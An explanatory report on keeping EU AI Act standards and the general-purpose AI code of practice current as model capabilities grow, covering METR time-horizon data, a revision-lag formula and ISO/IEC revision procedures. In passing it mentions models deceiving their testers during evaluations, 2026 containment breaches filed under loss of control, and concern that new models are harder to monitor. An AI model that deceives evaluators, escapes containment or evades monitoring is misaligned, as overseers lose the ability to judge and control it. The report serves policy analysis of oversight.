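# Keeping AI Codes of Practice and Technical Standards Current as Models Change

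## What AI codes and technical standards do in law

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. Many of them fall on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or works as a safety component in a medical device, and on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their own products. A provider, in the Act, is whoever develops a system or model and places it on the market under its own name. The Act sets out what both groups of providers must achieve and leaves most of the method to technical standards, codes of practice and official guidance.

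This arrangement is older than AI, and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, describes it as the usual pattern of EU product law. The legislature sets essential requirements, and technical standards define concrete ways to meet them. One reason is that several methods may serve the same goal. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), gives the example of copyright, where the EU AI Act requires model providers to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but different companies may use different technical means to do so. Another reason is that standards are easier to keep up to date. Under *Recital 121* of the Act, standards are meant to supply technical solutions "in line with the state of the art", which means the best methods generally available at a given time. Changing the Act takes a Commission proposal and the agreement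 of both the Parliament and the Council of member state governments, as happened with the amendment of July 2026, whereas a committee can replace a test method in a standard without those steps.

### From a legal duty to a test

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025, covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Providers must evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. The article doesn't specify which protocols or tools to use, or what score counts as passing.

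The general-purpose AI code, a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, adds further detail. In its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the companies that sign the code (signatories) recognise that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Appendix 3.2 of the chapter applies this idea to elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do, because a short test without tools can make a dangerous model look harmless. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, summarises the appendix's requirements. According to that summary, signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, minimise the chance that the model deceives its testers,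 and match the means of people who might misuse the model. The appendix's examples include adjusting how much computation the model may spend on an answer, adding scaffolding (software that lets a model plan and use tools), and training the model further for the task.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code also requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators to test their models. The exceptions are when a model is comparable to one already proven safe or when reasonable efforts to find an evaluator have failed. Evaluators need adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards.

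The developer decides the rest, first in its own safety framework and then in the design of each test. The Future of Life Institute found developers' reports on 2025 models that described cyberattack evaluations with flexible limits on how much text a model could process. Reports on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks included "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. The developer chose the number of attempts; the Act contains nothing so specific, and Appendix 3.2 lists kinds of adjustment but sets no quantities.

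### Who writes each text, and who may change it

A technical standard is a document in which experts agree on a common way of doing something. International standards on AI come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards organisations and national committees. Only ISO and IEC can change the text of these standards. An international standard has no force of its own under the AI Act, however widely companies follow it. For example, the European Commission found that the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001:2023, on management systems for AI, do not match the quality management system the Act requires, and asked for a new European standard instead.

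A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission requests in order to give technical detail to an EU law. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, are writing the harmonised standards for the AI Act through a joint committee called JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. The Commission's request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Commission officials attend JTC 21 meetings as observers and take no part in the drafting. A harmonised standard gains its legal effect only when the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, a step known as citation. If the standards bodies later revise the text, the Commission must therefore cite the new version before it has legal effect.

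Under the EU AI Act's *Article 56*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, encourages and facilitates the drawing up, review and adaptation of codes of practice for those models. The AI Office has no separate legal personality to speak of, since the amended Act's definitions, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), equate references to the AI Office with references to the Commission. The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, gives an opinion on each code, and the Commission must take "utmost account" of it when judging whether the code is adequate. Under the Act's *Recital 116*, the AI Office may also consult the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises it, while a code is being prepared.

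The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting of the general-purpose AI code. The European Commission counts more than 1,400 participants, from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and member states, and more than 1,600 written submissions. The code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose AI models and correspond to Article 53 of the Act; the Transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities associated with such risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

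In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. The signatories have formed a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code consistently. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and the AI Office will invite them to sign again if it facilitates a new version. A second code under the Act, on labelling AI-generated content, appeared in June 2026, and the Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* explains who may join it.

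Guidance is the European Commission's own reading of the law. The Commission can revise this guidance without asking companies to sign anything. Its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, for instance, explain which models the rules cover and who counts as the provider. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that ignores them is relying on the Court to disagree with the Commission.

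The last type of document is the company's own safety framework, in which a developer describes how it assesses the dangers of its models and what it will do about them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists several that were in force in November 2025, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Meta also had one, although it had not signed the code. Each company writes its own framework and may change it. The framework alone has no standing under the AI Act, but signatories to the code's Safety and Security chapter commit to creating, implementing and updating a Safety and Security Framework, and the AI Office can hold them to that commitment. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has drafted a model text for a hypothetical developer, *Example Safety and Security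 Framework (Draft)* (2025). It draws mainly on the code and secondarily on other sources, including California's transparency law for frontier AI, SB 53. Its headings include monitoring after release and the assignment of responsibility for risk inside the company.

### Presumption of conformity and the weaker benefit of signing

Of the texts described so far, only a harmonised standard can shift the burden of proof. Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, authorities must presume that a system or model that follows a cited harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" is rebuttable. For example, if a provider of recruitment software follows a cited standard on data quality, an authority that considers the data inadequate has to show why, whereas a provider that used its own method would have to justify it.

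Harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity that codes do not. The European Commission calls this presumption "unique to harmonised standards", but Article 41 of the EU AI Act also gives it to "common specifications" written by the Commission. The Commission may write these if standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something unsuitable, and no citation of a harmonised standard is expected. Recital 121 treats common specifications as an exceptional fallback. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the parts of the specifications that overlap with it.

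Signing the code gives a provider less than following a harmonised standard does. Article 55 allows providers to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, but only the standard gives a presumption of conformity. The amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), confirmed this. Its recital 41 describes codes as having "limited legal effect" and rules out a presumption of conformity. For that reason, the legislature also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, a binding measure that applies across the Union. Codes are still assessed for adequacy and the results published, and the general-purpose AI code has received a positive assessment.

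A signatory can point to the EU's general-purpose AI code as an accepted route to compliance, but no rule requires the Commission to presume that the signatory has complied. Mistakes on this point are common. The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026), an entry in a widely used policy database, says the code creates a presumption of conformity. A compliance officer who relied on that would overestimate the company's protection.

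The benefits of signing are mostly administrative. For signatories, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they adhere to the code. Other providers must show that they comply by other adequate means, for example through a gap analysis comparing their measures with the code's. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. A company that opts out of one chapter loses these benefits only for that chapter, as xAI did with the transparency and copyright chapters.

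The code is voluntary, but at present it matters more than harmonised standards for general-purpose AI models. The standards in preparation address high-risk systems, so no provider of a general-purpose AI model can yet claim a presumption of conformity from one. Since 2 August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to enforce these providers' obligations with fines. The Commission maintains that the code creates no obligations beyond the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. Both can be true, because a duty as broad as "state of the art" evaluation may require more than companies were already doing, and the code first set out that duty in detail.

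### A fixed text for changing models

These documents must stay unchanged for a while to be useful. Developers need to know well before a release which tests they must run. Evaluators need to use the same protocol to compare two models, and to fine a provider, a regulator needs wording that was in force when the provider acted. The presumption of conformity applies only to the text the Commission cited, and a company's signature covers only the text it signed, so better wording changes little in law until the Commission or the signatories act again.

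The models, meanwhile, can gain new capabilities within months. The texts that can follow them most easily tend to be those with the least legal force. A company can rewrite its framework alone, and the Commission can reissue its guidance alone. A new code needs willing signatories, and a harmonised standard needs both the standards bodies and the Commission. (International standards are the exception: they take agreement among many countries and still have no effect of their own under the Act.)

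Drafters try to avoid this problem by writing "state of the art" instead of naming a specific method. If Appendix 3.2 had set a maximum length for a test run, the limit might have suited models that work for minutes but hidden much of what a model can do when it works for a day. Its open wording avoids that but makes the requirement less certain. Somebody has to decide what the state of the art is on the day of the test, and the provider and the AI Office may disagree. Even with this wording, the European Commission expects the code to need periodic updates, though it credits the code's chairs with making it as future-proof as possible.

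Having no standard in place also causes problems. When the EU's legislature postponed the main duties for high-risk systems in July 2026, it cited the late arrival of standards as one reason. The starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

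## How to tell that a code or standard is out of date

The parts of a code or standard usually go out of date at different speeds. A rule about who in a company is responsible for risk can stay sound for years, while a test method in the same document can stop working within months. Maintainers therefore have to check definitions, process duties, lists of risks, test methods and numerical limits separately.

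### Which parts age first

Definitions usually last. The AI Act describes a general-purpose AI model by its ability to perform many different tasks, which still fits the models of 2026. A definition fails when it excludes a new kind of product that the drafters would have wanted to include, or when companies and the regulator cannot agree on how to classify a product. Disputes about scope may well start with products like AI companions and AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the AI Office asked the Forum, which advises it on the Act, to discuss AI agents or AI companions in November 2026, though that doesn't mean the Act's definitions have failed.

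Process duties also go out of date slowly. Measure 8.1 of the general-purpose AI code requires a signatory to define and allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. None of these responsibilities depends on what a model can do. The duty would have failed if a company complied fully and still failed to address a serious risk, for instance because the person who owned the risk had no power to delay a release. Unclear wording is a smaller problem. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) finds that Measure 8.1 needs clarifying more than the rest of Commitment 8, and supplies a checklist for it that leaves the code's text unchanged.

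A list of risks can go out of date by missing a new risk, though its existing entries seldom become wrong. The code's Safety and Security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A serious incident or a credible test result that fits none of the four would show that the list is incomplete. The containment breaches of 2026 don't show this, because loss of control was already on the list.

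Test methods go out of date much faster. METR's set of tasks for measuring AI agents, introduced in March 2025, is a good example. Most of the tasks behind the original measurements took human contractors eight hours or less (METR, 2026), so METR had to build longer ones. It released a larger set in January 2026. By March, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, was calling the benchmark "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models passed so much of it that it could hardly distinguish between them. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it published results from a further set with much longer tasks. A code that had named the March 2025 tasks as its official test would have needed to replace them twice in twenty months.

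Numerical limits can fail just as quickly when a number is used as a proxy for a capability. For instance, the Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations would fail if models trained with less computation had the dangerous capabilities it was meant to cover.

### How fast models are changing

The most widely used measure of the pace is METR's "time horizon". METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, six times each. For each agent METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

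P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. In a note on its modelling, METR (2026) multiplies h by (1/4)^(1/β) to get the 80% horizon, so an agent with β = 1 has an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon.

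The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, not by how long an agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, so an agent doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

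METR's (2026) announcement of its larger task set reports that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months in the original data, which covered 2019 to 2025. Growth has since been faster. In January 2026 one of the method's main developers, writing for METR (2026), estimated that the horizon had grown about sixfold in nine months, or doubled every three and a half months. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for METR's extended plot and reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.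 Four months is therefore the better figure to plan with today.

A January forecast shows how the choice of figure can affect a prediction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting a time horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026, slightly above the long-run trend. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for that model's successor, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative.

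Single measurements are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would take more than a year to grow from the bottom of that range to the top. One reason for the uncertainty is that METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The doubling time could still be off if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

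Another objection is that doublings in time horizon may not all represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They estimated how hard each task was for the AI systems and compared this with how long it took people. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that took people 2 minutes and those that took 30, so a jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. They don't dispute the exponential growth. Difficulty rose fairly steadily above 30 minutes, where the best models now are, so recent doublings should be roughly comparable with one another within the range the tasks cover.

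The critic Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), comparing extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Some of the gap arises because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, whereas work inside a company is messier. METR's November update gives similar evidence. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

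How much this matters depends on what the code or standard covers. Finding a software flaw and breaking into a test network resemble METR's tasks, so people writing rules on cyber risk should assume the fast pace. A rule based on AI not yet being able to plan a research programme may stay valid for longer.

The Remote Labor Index is a useful check because it relies on human judgement. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that built the index with the data company Scale AI, reports results from it in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Agents receive real freelance projects (240, according to The Decoder) in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis, and human evaluators decide whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours, according to Scale AI. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of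 projects in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached about 16% in July 2026, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

This series cannot be used to estimate a doubling time, because a score of 41.3% can double only once before it nears the 100% ceiling. Part of the July increase may come from the better scaffolding the Center for AI Safety used in that round. Even so, if a drafter had written in a code in October 2025 that AI agents fail at nearly all freelance projects, the statement would have been right at the time but badly wrong thirteen months later.

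### Revision lag

Revision lag is the age of the evidence behind a text at the moment a new text replaces it. Suppose drafters collect their evidence at the start and take D months to publish. The next revision starts T months after publication and takes another D months. By the time the new text appears, the old evidence is D + T + D months old, so:

revision lag = 2D + T

Dividing by the doubling time gives the number of doublings that the old text has missed.

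If drafting takes nine months and revision starts two years after publication (D = 9, T = 24), drafters who collect evidence in January 2027 will publish in October 2027, start revising in October 2029 and replace the text in July 2030. The evidence will then be 42 months old. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every seven months, it will have doubled six times, making it 64 times as long. With a doubling time of four months, it would be about 1,450 times as long, after 10.5 doublings. The second figure is not a forecast, since it assumes that the trend will hold for years at task lengths METR has barely begun to measure. Even so, evidence from January 2027 would be of little use for judging what models can do in July 2030.

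Drafting time counts twice in the formula, so shortening it by one month saves two months, while starting the revision a month earlier saves one. If drafting takes nine months and the doubling time is four months, the evidence is more than two doublings old at publication. By early December 2026, the general-purpose AI code, published in July 2025, had been out for almost 17 months, or about four doublings at that pace, not counting drafting time.

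The formula gives an upper limit, because drafters can consider new evidence while they write. If they do so until one month before publication, the first D falls to one month and the lag falls from 42 months to 34. The second D stays the same, because the old text remains in force while they write its replacement. For a harmonised standard, the wait for citation adds to the lag.

| Procedure | Lag in months | Doublings at 7 months | Doublings at 4 months |
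|---|---|---|---|
| Nine months' drafting, next revision after two years | 42 | 6.0 | 10.5 |
| The same, with evidence accepted until a month before publication | 34 | 4.9 | 8.5 |
| Nine months' drafting, next revision after one year | 30 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Nine months' drafting, next revision starts at once | 18 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Four months' drafting, next revision starts at once | 8 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

A committee that revises continuously still falls 4.5 doublings behind if each round takes nine months. To stay within two doublings at the current pace, it would have to finish each round in four months and start the next immediately, or accept new evidence until very late in each round.

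The doubling time may not stay at four months either. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in October 2026 and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check this. If the estimate is right and the acceleration continues, any calculation with a fixed doubling time will understate how far a code or standard has fallen behind.

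A long lag damages some parts of a text more than others. After ten doublings, duties to name someone responsible for risk and to assess risk before release would still make sense, but a named benchmark would probably have become useless, as METR's tasks almost did after ten months. The formula is therefore most useful when a maintainer applies it clause by clause. The maintainer can record the date of the newest evidence behind each test method and number, then count the doublings since that date.

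Drafters can keep the duty in the text that is slow to change and put the benchmark in one that is quick to replace. The AI Office is still working on test methods, so writing today's methods into the slower text would lock them in too early. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, for example, seeks experts for a workshop on evaluating general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.

### Signals that should start a revision

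Scheduled reviews are enough when a code or standard goes out of date slowly, but a model released a month after one review may make a test useless long before the next. The maintainer therefore also needs a list of events that trigger an early review.

Incidents are the most visible sign that a code or standard may be out of date. Before anyone redrafts the text after an incident, somebody has to find out whether the company followed it. If it didn't, the problem is enforcement, and new wording would change little. If the company did follow the text and the harm happened anyway, the relevant duty or test is too weak. If the text doesn't mention that kind of incident, its list of risks needs a new entry. The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they have changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices since their 2026 incidents, and the answers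 could help to sort these cases. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that the Commission also wants information on whether new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If they are, any test or safeguard that relies on monitoring should be reviewed, even where no incident has occurred.

When new models pass a test easily, that is an earlier warning, because it appears before anyone is harmed. If every new model passes a test of dangerous capability, the test can no longer separate a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one, and the maintainer needs a harder version. If every model passes a test of its safeguards, the safeguards may have improved, or developers may have learned to pass that particular test. Trying new attacks can help show which. Very wide confidence intervals, as with Opus 4.6, are another sign that a test is nearing the limit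 of what it can measure.

An error in a method needs correcting even if models have not changed. In March 2026 METR found that a mistake in its curve fitting had affected its published time horizons, and it corrected them on its website. Correcting the same mistake in a standard would require a formal change.

The Scientific Panel, which is outside the companies, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the AI Act. It may do so when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for being classed as a model with systemic risk. The alert must give reasons and describe the facts. After informing the AI Board, the Commission may then request information and evaluate the model.

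An alert concerns a particular model, and Article 90 doesn't require anyone to revise the code. Those who maintain the code should still ask why it didn't catch the problem. If the provider had followed the code and its Model Report showed nothing unusual, the tests behind that report are the first thing to check.

The European Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's work up to 23 November without mentioning an alert. By then the panel had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. It had also begun to plan work on evaluations, cyber risk, CBRN risks, loss of control, and "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks". These plans cover all four risks named in the code and add socio-technical risks. If the panel concludes that socio-technical risks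 deserve a separate assessment, the code's list will need a new entry.

The AI Office's technology stocktaking is, or could become, the most regular of these signals. In November 2026 the AI Office gave the Advisory Forum a review of recent developments in capabilities, incidents, industrial use and the automation of AI research. According to Uuk, the AI Board discussed a technological stocktaking two days later. The Board expects to meet again in early March, after about three and a half months, which is a little less than one doubling at the current pace. If the AI Office repeated the exercise for each meeting and listed the clauses of the code that new evidence had made out of date, the Board would learn that a test method was failing while there was still time to replace it.

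## Revising an international standard

When one of these signals appears, the committee responsible for an international standard can start a revision if it considers a change necessary. The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1 (21st edition, ISO/IEC 2026), which set the common rules of procedure, allow this at any time. The familiar five-year figure is the longest that the first edition of a standard can go before its first review.

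The committee for AI is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC. Experts write the drafts in working groups, and national standards bodies vote on them. The votes of P-members, the national bodies that have committed to participate actively, matter most.

### The five-year review

ISO and IEC are changing how they review standards. In a May 2026 circular, ISO (2026) told its committees that the new Directives would apply from 5 October 2026, but the new review rules only from 1 May 2027. Until then, committees keep using systematic review, the periodic vote on whether to confirm, change or withdraw a published standard. According to the OECD, ISO applies systematic review to all its documents and launches the ballots in batches four times a year. ISO's national members have 20 weeks to vote in each ballot.

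From May 2027, every document will instead have a "stability date". This date is a year, and the committee expects the text to stay unchanged until the end of it. For a first edition, it can be at most five years away. At the start of each calendar year, national bodies receive a list of the documents whose stability dates fall in that year and collect users' views on them. The committee's secretariat or one of its subgroups then recommends what to do, and the committee must decide before the stability date passes. The new rules set no ballot period for this decision, except that a vote by correspondence to withdraw a document must last at least six weeks.

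The committee has the same options as before:

- **Confirm:** the text stays as it is and gets a new stability date, up to 12 years after the confirmation. A committee can confirm a standard any number of times.
- **Revise or amend:** the committee opens a new project, which then goes through the drafting stages described below.
- **Withdraw:** the standard ceases to be valid.

Under the 12-year limit, a standard published in 2026 and confirmed in 2031 might not come up for review again until 2043, which is a long wait for a fast-moving subject. A committee can avoid this by choosing an earlier review date at the start or by bringing the date forward later. For a test method, a review after one or two years would be sensible. But the review only determines whether the standard will be revised, and drafting the revision takes additional time.

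### From the decision to a new edition

A new standard needs a ballot of 8 or 12 weeks before work can start. A revision skips this ballot. The committee decides to revise the standard, names a project leader, sets target dates and calls for experts. The decision needs a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting, but only if the new edition will have a wider scope.

A working group then writes a working draft, for which the Directives set no separate time limit. When the experts agree on a text, it goes to the whole committee as a committee draft, and members have 8 to 16 weeks to comment. The chair can skip this stage if the experts already agree.

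All national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote on the enquiry draft. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count. When only P-members vote, the limit on negative votes is the harder condition to meet. If 30 of them vote, 20 votes in favour satisfy the two-thirds rule, but eight against are enough to defeat the draft. A defeated draft can return for an eight-week vote, go back to the committee stage or continue as a technical specification, which has fewer stages. The committee can also cancel the project.

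If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise the working group revises it, and national bodies have another six weeks to vote on a final draft under the same majority rules. Nobody can change the technical content at that point. ISO and IEC keep any comments for the next review.

These limits add up to 52 weeks. After the 12-week enquiry vote, the secretariat has up to 16 weeks to prepare the final text, and the central office has up to 12 weeks to send it out. The final vote takes six weeks and publication up to six more. The technical content is fixed for the last 24 weeks. If a new model made one of the standard's tests useless during that time, the committee would have to publish the test anyway or stop the project.

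Under the Directives, the whole project is also automatically cancelled if it has not reached the final vote stage within 36 months, though an international standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. Since the final vote and publication come after this deadline, a revision can take about three and a half years, or four and a half with the extension. Time spent on interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories test the same method, doesn't count toward the deadline. This exception could matter for AI evaluations, where a committee may want to know whether different testers get the same result from the same model.

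### Smaller changes and quicker documents

A new edition opens the whole text to discussion, which is useful when parts of the standard no longer fit together. The committee has other options for smaller problems and for subjects that aren't ready for a full standard.

| Type of change or document | When to use it | Approval | Main time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | An error or ambiguity that could lead to wrong or unsafe use | Central office decides, no national ballot | None set |
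| Amendment | Part of the text needs changing | Same votes as a new edition | 36 months to reach the final vote, plus up to 12 |
| New edition | The whole text needs reconsidering | Two-thirds of P-members' votes, at most a quarter of all votes against | 36 months to reach the final vote, plus up to 12 |
| Technical specification | The subject is still developing | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in an eight-week ballot | 36 months to reach the ballot, first review within five years |
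| Publicly available specification | The market needs something urgently | Simple majority of P-members' votes in an eight-week ballot | 36 months to reach the ballot, expires after six years at most |

Corrections don't require the national votes. ISO and IEC publish a corrigendum, which lists the changes, together with a corrected version of the standard. If METR's method for measuring time horizons had been an international standard, a corrigendum might have fixed the curve-fitting mistake of March 2026. It couldn't have replaced the tasks that had become too easy, because the Directives rule out corrections that only update outdated information.

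The new Directives also introduce clarifications, which explain how to apply an existing text. Testing laboratories and certification bodies can ask for one, and the responsible group has four weeks to answer after accepting the request. A clarification can settle what a vague test instruction means, but it cannot add or change a requirement.

An amendment goes through the same stages as a new edition, so the rules don't make it faster, but there is less to argue about because the rest of the standard is closed to comments. A standard can have at most two separate amendments, and a third change requires a new edition. When an amendment is published, the committee also updates the stability date of the whole document, so a narrow amendment can postpone the review of the parts it didn't change.

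Technical specifications suit subjects on which agreement is not expected soon. They can contain requirements, as an international standard does, and ISO and IEC can publish competing specifications with different technical solutions. No enquiry vote is needed, and the committee stage is optional. Under the 2026 Directives, the review of a first technical specification can take place as late as five years after publication, as with an international standard, although older descriptions often list a shorter review period as another advantage.

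A publicly available specification, or PAS, needs the least agreement. Its only compulsory stage is an eight-week ballot. The committee can write the text itself or adopt a document that an outside organisation has already published. If it adopts one, the chair alone can start the ballot. If a non-profit had published a good protocol for testing AI agents, this would probably be the quickest way to turn it into an ISO or IEC document. A PAS must not conflict with an existing international standard, and after six years it must become another type of document or be withdrawn. Carmakers and their suppliers may soon have an example to work with, since a February 2026 list of new projects includes proposals for two such specifications on road vehicles, safety and AI (ISO, 2026).

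### The AI vocabulary and generative AI

ISO/IEC 22989 shows how long even a partial change to an AI standard can take. The standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines the terms that other AI standards use. It was published on 19 July 2022, about four months before ChatGPT was released, and did not define "large language model", "foundation model" or "prompt".

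SC 42 began work on an amendment about 15 months later. At a meeting in Seoul in April 2024, the committee gave the project 36 months and set publication for 26 October 2026, which puts the start in late October 2023 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024).

The draft amendment, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), went to a 12-week enquiry vote from 25 August to 17 November 2025. This was ahead of schedule, since SC 42 had planned to be consulting on the committee draft, one stage earlier, in late October. The draft defines a foundation model as an AI model that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks. It also has entries for tokens, diffusion models and retrieval-augmented generation (looking up relevant data to improve a model's answer), and a short passage on AI alignment. Most of this is new text and the older definitions stay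 in place, so the vocabulary, like lists of risks, had become outdated through omissions.

Some of the concepts missing from the standard were older than the standard. Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most large language models, in 2017, so it will be nine or ten years old by the time its definition is added to the vocabulary.

Despite its early lead, the amendment was not published quickly. In June 2026 the British catalogue entry, BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), still listed only the August 2025 draft. A catalogue entry for the European version gives 17 March 2027 as the publication date. If that date holds, European users will get the new definitions almost 41 months after the project began and 56 months after the standard came out.

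SC 42 registered ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2* (2025) on 26 October 2025, while national bodies were still voting on the first amendment. The 2026 Directives allow this overlap once the earlier project has reached the enquiry stage. The overlap saves time, but if SC 42 publishes both amendments, it will reach the limit of two. It would then have to prepare a new edition to add terms for another new kind of AI system.

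### The management system standard before its first review

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (ISO/IEC 42001) came out on 18 December 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages the AI systems it develops or uses, and auditors can certify that the organisation meets them.

Its first five years end in December 2028. ISO plans to switch to stability dates in May 2027, so the new procedure should already apply. National bodies would hear of the review at the start of 2028, and SC 42 would have to decide by the end of that year. ISO has promised guidance on moving existing standards to the new system, and that guidance could still change the details.

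If SC 42 confirms the standard in December 2028, the 2023 text could stay in place until 2040 without another review. If it decides to revise the standard instead, the new edition could appear at the end of 2031 on a three-year schedule. A project that used every time limit in full, including the extension, would finish around the middle of 2033, when the 2023 text would be nine and a half years old.

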